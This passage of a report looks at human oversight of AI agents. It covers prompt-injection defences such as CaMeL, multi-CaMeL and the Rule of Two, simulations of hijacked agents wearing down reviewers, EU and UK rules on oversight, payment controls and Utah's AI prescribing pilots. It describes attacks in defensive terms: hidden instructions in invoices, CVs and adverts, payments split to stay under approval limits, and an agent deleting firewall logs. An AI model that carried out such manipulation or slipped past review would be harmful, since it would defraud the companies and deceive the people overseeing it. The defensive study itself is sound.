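The invoice agent has all three properties, and none is easy to remove because its job is to read strangers' invoices, use supplier records, and pay people. Under the rule, it therefore still needs human approval, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Meta recommends the rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

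In *New prompt injection papers*, Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) objects that the rule treats A and C together as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if a stranger's text controls what it changes. For instance, it could post abuse under its owner's name. But a company that reads "sensitive systems" broadly would put many of these cases under B.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

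CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that fixes which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
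2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a second model reads the document and returns a value, such as an amount. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees the value.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the company's rules.

Suppose the program for the invoice agent is "read the invoice, extract the amount, pay the account on file". The hidden text can't add a step that changes the account on file, because the planning model finished the program before the agent opened the PDF. The text can still make the second model return the wrong amount. A rule requiring the amount to match the purchase order could catch that.

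Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 agent tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used about 2.8 times as much text, and no attacks of the type it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL isn't designed to prevent a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, which a person may then act on. Its designers also showed that some information can leak indirectly, for example through errors that an attacker deliberately triggers.

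### What researchers have built on CaMeL

The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator never acted on the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data out. Splitting the invoice agent in two to satisfy the Rule of Two could fail in the same way.

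Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Two older models account for nearly all of the improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 0.0% against GPT-5.5, though the attacks were fixed in advance and a determined attacker might do better. On a set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

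Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. These plans average about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add a step but may be able to choose between existing ones. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advert can get the agent to click through to a malicious site.

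When an agent's plan is a program written in advance, software can also check the whole plan before any step runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this to enforce human checkpoints. Suppose a company requires the incident response team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan, rejects the plan if any path lacks the approval, and shows the planning model which path failed so that it can add the approval. Checking early avoids having to undo half-finished work. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

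### A simulation of rules and reviewers together

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated how human review and fixed rules combine, using 13 tasks and 12 tools. In the worst case, the attacker controlled the model completely, and the model tried every variant of every attack it had and kept sending requests to the reviewer. The researchers scored each run by the worst unauthorised action that took effect. Writing a false report scored 3 out of 10, changing a machine's settings 9 and sending out confidential data 10. They classed actions rated 8 or more as severe.

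| Defence against a fully compromised model | Runs with a severe action | Runs with any unauthorised action | Average harm (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review, no policy check | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Task-bound permissions alone | 0% | 23.1% | 0.69 |
| Permissions plus review of severe actions | 0% | 23.1% | 0.69 |
| Permissions plus review triggered by untrusted data | 0% | 8.7% | 0.26 |

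Reviewing severe actions added no protection beyond the permissions, which had already blocked them all. The remaining attacks used permitted actions with bad content, such as a report that wrongly described a pressure reading as normal. Review helped when it covered these milder actions after the agent had read untrusted data. This broader review required 0.57 approval requests per harmless task, compared with 0.31 when people reviewed only severe actions.

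The researchers assumed the reviewer's behaviour and did not measure it. They set the catch rate at

0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

where L is the average number of harmless requests per task and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. With L at 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of dangerous actions at first, 36% when k reaches 10 and 17% when it reaches 20. The starting rate is generous next to the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Even without any decline in attention, severe actions got through in 92.6% of runs, because small chances of a miss add up over many attempts. On the other hand, the simulated model can carry on after each refusal, whereas a real reviewer might shut it down after the second attempt to mail out the customer database.

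The study's design also partly explains the 0% for task-bound permissions, as the paper acknowledges. The permissions allowed exactly the actions that the scoring counted as authorised, and no company's rules will be that complete. When each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing, average harm rose to 1.62 with permissions alone and to 0.80 with review triggered by untrusted data. Review therefore prevented more harm when the rules had gaps.

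In a small, separate test, the researchers ran the same tasks with two real open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each faced 156 attacks with the task-bound permissions in place. The smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attacks and the larger in 84%, but the action took effect in only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks, respectively. All the successful attacks involved the false pressure report. The permissions didn't reduce the number of harmless tasks that either model completed. Both models are far weaker than current commercial ones, the attacks didn't adapt, and no human reviewer took part.

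### A cap on approval requests

A hijacked agent can wear a reviewer down by asking repeatedly. One remedy is a cap on approval requests, after which the software refuses every further request in that run. Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row counts refusals, whereas this cap also counts requests that the reviewer approved. In the simulation, it made a large difference when human review was the only defence:

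| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe action | Average harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100% | 10.00 | 99.5% |

When permissions were also task-bound, a cap of one request cut average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and lowered the completion rate by half a percentage point. These figures depend on the same assumed reviewer. The simulated tasks had only one to three planned steps, and an agent that runs overnight may have good reason to ask several times. A company could set the cap per task and have the agent stop at the limit until someone has reviewed the whole run.

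### When fixed rules block useful work

Fixed rules suit work that someone can plan in advance, but much office work isn't like that. A shopping agent may learn only at the checkout that it needs a code from the user's email. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 such tasks for *AgentDyn*, in which the agent has to change its plan and follow some helpful instructions from outside. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, so CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo is weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks that do.

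On three of the stronger models the researchers tested, undefended agents completed 52% to 60% of the new tasks. Agents using Progent completed 7% to 25%, and agents using a filter that chooses the permitted tools at the start completed 2% to 8%. Agents using CaMeL completed none. The filter removed tools that the agents later needed, and CaMeL couldn't depart from its original program. The researchers had told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so nobody could approve a step that the rules didn't cover.

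*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares groups of agents of different sizes and structures. It concludes that a better arrangement of the agents can recover only some of the usefulness lost to tracking untrusted data. Recovering the rest requires a safe way to clear particular data for use.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found that enforcing rules at the moment an agent acts stopped the unsafe steps observed in the study, but that blocking alone could leave legitimate tasks unfinished. When an action is refused, the agent also needs a permitted way to complete the job.

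*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes one such limit, a rule enforced by software outside the model. In its example, a user asks an agent to buy a shirt again, and an advert in the user's email contains an instruction to buy diet pills. The rule requires the product number to come from the user's order history, so the software blocks the pills. It then returns a message that identifies the broken rule and points the agent to the order history, where the agent finds the shirt. On the AgentDyn tasks, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence.

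That result is evidence against the claim that fixed rules must make an agent less useful, but it doesn't show that good rules are easy to write. The researchers had a language model draft rules for each task from examples they had written, then checked the drafts by hand. They knew the tasks in advance, which a company usually doesn't. Their rules also apply to one action at a time, so they may miss harm that builds up over several steps.

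An explanation that helps the agent recover can also give an attacker another way to hijack the agent if it contains outside text. *Kaer* (2026) restricts agents' failure reports to a fixed list of reasons, so a hijacked agent can report "file not found" but can't write the new plan. *APPA* (2026) has a separate branch of the agent read the untrusted material and return only an answer in a fixed format. The main agent can then continue, whereas under strict labels one untrusted document could block all its later steps.

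A list of allowed actions blocks unanticipated harmful actions that a list of forbidden ones would miss, but it also blocks legitimate actions that nobody anticipated. A company can have a person decide whether to approve each blocked request, and it can expand the list to include requests that keep coming up and are always legitimate.

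## What do laws and regulators require of human review?

General laws on AI and data protection rarely require a person to approve each action an AI agent takes. EU law instead requires human oversight of certain kinds of AI system, and gives people rights when software alone makes an important decision about them. The most specific advice on agents is voluntary and comes from cyber security agencies and Singapore. A company whose agent pays invoices could therefore remove every human checkpoint without breaking most of these rules, though payment rules may still forbid it.

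### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. It can also qualify because its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit.

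Only the listed uses within each area count as high-risk, so most office agents fall outside the Act's strictest rules. The list includes ranking job applicants but not paying suppliers. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, as in David C's example, would therefore be attacking a high-risk system, while a criminal who hides one in an invoice usually would not.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with several ways in which a company might try to avoid the high-risk label:

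- **Adding a reviewer.** This doesn't change the classification, which depends on the system's purpose. Human involvement can help show that a system does only a narrow or preparatory task, which may exempt it, but no system that profiles people can use this exemption.
- **Splitting the work.** Agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, even if some of them would be exempt alone.
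- **Excluding high-risk uses in the small print.** This fails if the provider's marketing promotes those uses. A general agent advertised for every kind of work can be high-risk unless the provider consistently limits its purpose.

The European Commission explains that a customer also takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A company that buys an all-purpose office agent and uses it to rank job applicants should check whether it has become a provider.

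The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, where appropriate and proportionate:

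- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires approval before each action. A deployer could keep a human on the loop if this suits the risk. For an agent that rejects job applications, it may be enough for a supervisor to reverse a wrong rejection the next morning. For an agent that controls a gas network, the provider would probably need an earlier checkpoint or a technical limit, because a stop button helps only if someone presses it in time.

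The safe-state requirement also matters for agents that work in several steps. Stopping an agent halfway through a change to 5,000 student records could leave some students with two exam places and others with none. A provider might need to make the agent finish or undo the current batch before halting.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior clerk who can see that a decision is wrong but may not change it lacks the necessary authority. The Act doesn't define "support", but it could reasonably include enough time, since people took much longer on the tasks where they found silent defects.

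Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The AI Act sets weaker training requirements for staff who work with AI outside the high-risk areas. Article 4, which applies to AI systems generally, originally required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the July 2026 amendment, companies only have to take measures to support AI literacy, and the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The Act therefore does not guarantee any standard of training for the clerk who approves an invoice agent's payments.

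### When two people must confirm

The Act's clearest human checkpoint is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Either person can stop a false match by refusing to confirm it. If each catches 60% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 84%. Two reviewers as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment would together catch only about 25%. Their errors are unlikely to be independent when both look at the same blurred photograph, but the word "separately" suggests that the second person must not simply countersign the first one's decision.

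EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can do serious harm. Police still may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely because software matched that person in recorded material. They also generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, to use the software in a targeted search for a suspect.

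### Why an approval step doesn't replace security

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the system's use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists attacks on training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV to change a ranking seems to fit the general description well, although the text doesn't name prompt injection.

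A provider can't meet this duty just by adding an approval prompt. Article 14 treats oversight as especially important for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which suggests that human oversight should supplement security measures rather than replace them. This reading fits the evidence on reviewers. However, the Act requires only solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and it is unclear what that means for a weakness that may never be completely fixed.

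*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. One gap is visible in the Act's text. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, with the relevant metrics, in its instructions for use, but neither Article 14 nor Article 15 requires a comparable figure for the people who oversee it. A buyer might learn that a recruitment agent is 94% accurate without learning how often its overseers notice its errors.

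### When the EU duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
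| Products and safety components under EU product law | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay happened mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management, while the rest were still in development.

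A provider that lawfully put a model of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until the provider significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. For AI agents, the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, since vendors may do this several times a year.

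### Automated decisions about people

Data protection law already applies, and it protects the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would normally have such an effect.

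Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a human meaningfully reviews the decision before it is made, Article 22 does not apply, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Otherwise, a human may review it afterwards if the affected person asks.

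This gives companies a reason to add a token reviewer. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A bank employee who sees only a score and a "confirm" button would probably fail that test.

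The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated her credit score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on that score. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

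Under the ruling, what matters is which step determines the outcome, even if a person acts last. If an insurer's agent scores claims for fraud and a clerk then refuses nearly every claim with a high score, the score may already be the decision, even though the clerk signs every letter. Anthropic's experiment with professional analysts suggests that this could easily happen.

### The UK test of meaningful involvement

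The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses token human review. It replaces Article 22 in UK law with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The government can also make regulations that state which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

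The new law also relaxes the rules on significant automated decisions. It keeps tight restrictions on those that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, but allows most others if the organisation provides safeguards. These safeguards must let people learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

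The second condition matters because even a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate system, so a company needs other evidence of real review. Records of what the reviewer looked at are one example. Written reasons may only repeat the agent's arguments.

These data protection rules cover only part of the security problem. They can protect a person from an automated refusal, but they give no right to human review to a company that loses €18,400 to a forged invoice.

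### What the cyber security agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six agencies in five countries, addresses attacks directly. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced it on May 1. It is the first guidance the five countries have issued specifically on agentic AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

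The agencies' first recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with human control to prevent an agent from moving on to riskier work by itself. This would limit the need for approvals but, taken literally, would also exclude the invoice agent and many agents already in use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also expect organisations to widen an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and to reverse the change if the agent fails.

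They recommend requiring more approval as the stakes rise. Several agents should agree on an action of moderate importance, and a person should also approve a high-stakes action. Agreement among agents may be weak protection if they all run on the same model and read the same poisoned email, so human approval probably provides most of the protection for high-stakes actions.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the guidance calls for human approval where an error could cause serious harm, such as before an agent resets a system, deletes critical records or sends data out of the network. Approval prompts make sense for the first two. Outgoing traffic is harder to review because an agent may open hundreds of web addresses in an hour and, as in the EchoLeak case, few people could recognise the one that carries stolen data. A company could have a person approve new destinations and have software block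 any that have not been approved.

The guidance also covers what happens around an approval:

- An agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when the situation is uncertain.
- Software should check permissions at each request, since an attacker can exploit an approval that the system stored at start-up.
- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions.
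- Staff should give priority to reviewing serious incidents, including those in which a reviewer refused an action.

The last point would help a company treat a refused payment as a possible warning of further attacks. The rule on logs addresses one of the guidance's examples, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the access to do both, so it destroys evidence that an auditor would need.

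The agencies give this as advice, using words such as "recommend" and "should", and the document creates no penalties. It may still influence contracts, insurance and disputes over whether a company took reasonable care. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the recommendation to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is also voluntary, but it gives more detail on where checkpoints belong. IMDA advises organisations to require human approval before high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as making a payment or permanently deleting files. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as trying to open a database outside its normal work. IMDA says users should be able to set their own limits too, such as a maximum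 purchase price.

Unusual behaviour is a useful addition because a fixed list of actions can't anticipate every attack. Reading the supplier database every day is routine for an invoice agent and would raise no alarm, whereas opening personnel files should. But software has to recognise unusual behaviour before it can ask anyone to review it, so reviewers may never see an attack that the software misses.

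IMDA expects human attention to decline. It advises organisations to keep approval requests clear and easy to digest, train supervisors to recognise common agent failures, and regularly audit whether the oversight works. These audits are similar to the planted tests used to measure a reviewer's catch rate, but the framework doesn't set a target rate.

### US rules and standards

The US has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to ensure suitable human oversight of "high-impact" AI and adequate training for the people who operate it. The memorandum doesn't generally bind private companies.

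In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight and for ensuring that operators are proficient. Organisations decide for themselves which actions need approval.

NIST addressed AI agents more directly in 2026. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure them, including how to limit and monitor their access. In February, the center launched an initiative on standards for agents, and another part of NIST proposed a project on agent identity and authorisation. Identity matters to human review because an approval is worth little if the records don't show which agent asked for it and on whose behalf.

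California's privacy agency has set a more concrete test. Human involvement keeps a decision outside its rules on automated technology only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This is close to the British and European approach. Businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must comply from January 1, 2027.

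### How the requirements compare

| Rule or guidance | Who reviews | Before or after the action | Competence and authority | Evidence that review works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People assigned by the deployer | Either, depending on risk | Competence, training, authority and support | Design must allow effective oversight; no catch rate |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | At least two people, with exceptions | Before acting on a match | Competence, training and authority | Separate confirmation of each match; no catch rate |
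| GDPR Article 22 | Someone at the organisation | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | Authority and competence to change the decision | Organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| UK data protection law | Someone meaningfully involved | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | Much the same, under the regulator's guidance | Reviewers should be able to show genuine assessment |
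| Six-agency guidance | Human reviewers, alongside other agents | Before high-stakes actions | General advice to build AI skills | Advises review of refused actions and incidents |
| Singapore's framework | Supervisors or users | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Training in common failures | Advises regular audits of oversight |
| NIST's risk framework | People in roles the organisation defines | Organisation decides | Operator proficiency | Advises assessing and documenting oversight |
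| California's privacy rules | A human reviewer | Before the decision | Ability to interpret the output and authority to change the decision | Reviewer must analyse the output and other information |

One well-designed checkpoint could meet several of these standards, but a checkpoint that satisfies one rule may do little to satisfy another. A lender's appeals desk gives rejected customers the human review that the GDPR provides for. It does nothing to stop an attacker who uses hidden text to get a loan approved, because approved applicants don't appeal.

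### Can reviewers do what the rules require?

Critics argue that such laws assign people a task they often fail at. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that knowing about a danger doesn't always make people more careful. The problem may also grow as systems become more reliable.

A second objection is that a company can name an overseer and then blame that person when the agent does harm, even if they had ten seconds per request and no way to check the facts. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that this human "needs a real job". The Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support gives them some grounds to object to an impossible role, but how much it protects them will depend on how authorities interpret those words.

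Companies may also satisfy the rules only on paper. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, finds that teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person has ever refused anything or could have.

Regulators partly address the risk that human review fails. The EU AI Act requires accuracy and security as well as human oversight, so it doesn't depend entirely on an alert person. The six agencies recommend overlapping controls and low-risk uses, which would leave less for a reviewer to catch. European and British data protection authorities can disregard a reviewer who merely confirms the software's decision. IMDA tells organisations to check whether their oversight still works.

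In November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission on science and ethics called for "meaningful human oversight" and argued that existing safeguards are no longer enough. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that they want stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for AI that is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Considering reversibility would make the law better suited to agents, because Annex III classifies systems by their area of use rather than by whether their actions can be undone.

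The Commission still plans to issue guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements, separate from its draft guidelines on classification. The planned guidelines could explain what evidence deployers should keep to show that their oversight is effective. Results from planted test cases would be stronger evidence than a training certificate, and companies can start collecting them before December 2027.

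## How is human control built into payments and medical processes?

Finance departments divide the steps of a payment among several people, and medical regulators allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. An AI agent that takes over the whole process removes these limits unless someone rebuilds them around it. The US state of Utah has begun rebuilding them for prescriptions, in public and in stages, and a company that uses an AI agent for invoices can use much of the same method.

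### Two people for one payment

In many companies, one employee enters a payment in the banking software and another releases it. The software blocks the login that entered a payment from also releasing it. This stops a dishonest employee who has no accomplice, and gives a second person a chance to notice mistakes.

A company can meet the software's requirement for two logins and still lose the protection of an independent second check, for example by giving one agent both logins or by using one agent to enter payments and another to release them. If a hidden instruction has a 5% chance of fooling each of two agents, and their errors are independent, it will fool both 0.25% of the time. But two copies of the same model reading the same invoice will often fail together, so the real figure could be close to 5%, and the bank's records would look the same either way.

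Entering and releasing a payment are not really separate duties if one piece of outside text could influence both. An agent can safely prepare payments if a person checks the original records before releasing them, or if ordinary code that never reads the invoice releases them.

Approval limits should apply to the total paid to each account over a period, such as a month, not just to each payment. If payments under €2,000 need no approval, a hijacked agent could send the €18,400 for the fake Harlow invoice as ten payments of €1,840.

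### Tying approval to an amount and a payee

EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, so the payer must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, Article 5 of Regulation 2018/389 adds a rule called dynamic linking. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. According to the regulation's preamble, the rule exists because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud.

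Dynamic linking ties a payment's confirmation code to its amount and payee. If a clerk confirms a payment of €18,400 to Harlow's account, a hijacked agent can't use that code to send €81,400 or to pay someone else. But like any check on the payment alone, dynamic linking doesn't help if the agent replaced Harlow's account number before the clerk confirmed the payment.

It also gives a reviewer little help with a large payment run. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* explains that the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. One confirmation can therefore release 2,000 payments, and hardly anyone will read every line first. Some corporate payment systems don't need strong customer authentication, because Article 17 of the regulation exempts dedicated business processes that the authorities consider equally secure.

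The bank can make a check that doesn't depend on anything the agent read. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer and warn the payer if they don't match. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation extends this check to other credit transfers and links refunds and compensation to a bank's failure to make the check. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect compliance to become mandatory in the first half of 2028.

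A criminal can get around the name check by opening an account in a similar name. Businesses may also opt out of the check for batches of payments, but a company that uses an AI agent to handle invoices should avoid this. The company's software should hold any payment that fails the check, because a hijacked agent could ignore the warning.

### Consent for a purchase the agent makes later

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records a user's consent to a purchase in digitally signed documents called mandates. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate for particular items at a particular price. If the agent will buy later, they sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. For example, a user who asks an agent to buy a flight when the price falls can set these conditions without yet knowing the exact amount or the seller. Visa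 and Mastercard announced their own schemes in 2025, in which the agent pays with a digital token instead of the card number.

A signed cart ties consent to the purchase about as tightly as dynamic linking does. An intent mandate for "running shoes under €120" lets the agent choose the shoes and the shop, and a manipulative web page could influence both choices. The price limit caps the loss, and the signature helps a bank settle a dispute, but neither shows that the user would have wanted that pair.

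EU law offers cardholders some protection against unexpectedly high charges. According to a question published by the European Banking Authority, they keep their rights under Article 76 of the EU's payment services directive. That article allows a refund of some payments collected by a seller if the payer didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected.

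Financial regulators have mostly addressed agents in general terms, so each firm still has to decide which payments a person should see. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions that also cover agents. In December, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned of agents that act without human approval or exceed their intended authority, and suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop. In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of AI in retail finance, including agents that act for customers.

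### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah residents could begin getting acne prescriptions from an AI system made by Nolla Health without visiting a doctor. Patients must be adults, verify their identity, answer questions and scan their face from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only preapproved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne. Someone who lies or submits a doctored photograph might therefore get the wrong acne treatment, but can't use the system to get an opioid.

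Physicians oversee the system less closely as it treats more patients. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design.

| Physician's role | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Reviews every prescription after issue | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
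| Reviews a sample after issue | Sample size and timing reported differently | 5–10% each month |

Accounts of Nolla's pilot differ on how often prescriptions are reviewed, which matters for safety. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews after issue, followed by weekly reviews of a sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company promising reviews "at least weekly", followed by reviews of a 10% sample each month. The company also says that two physicians independently approve each early prescription, and that a physician will continue to review every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

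Nolla says that before it can loosen the review, it must reach the patient numbers and 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to establish much. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. The true rate of serious adverse events could be as high as 3% even if none of the 100 patients has one.

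Reviewing a sample tends to catch repeated faults but miss isolated ones. With a 10% sample, a single dangerous prescription has a one in ten chance of being reviewed. If the same fault affects 29 patients, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. The physician may still not see that case for a month, which is more acceptable for an acne cream than for a heart medicine.

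Nolla remains responsible when a physician isn't checking every case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from excluding liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The company must also keep test systems separate from live ones and check that nobody has tampered with its software or data. The state's permission covers only the services in the agreed proposal, and every party must sign any change.

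The agreement relaxes state rules but can't waive federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

### The test of Doctronic's chatbot

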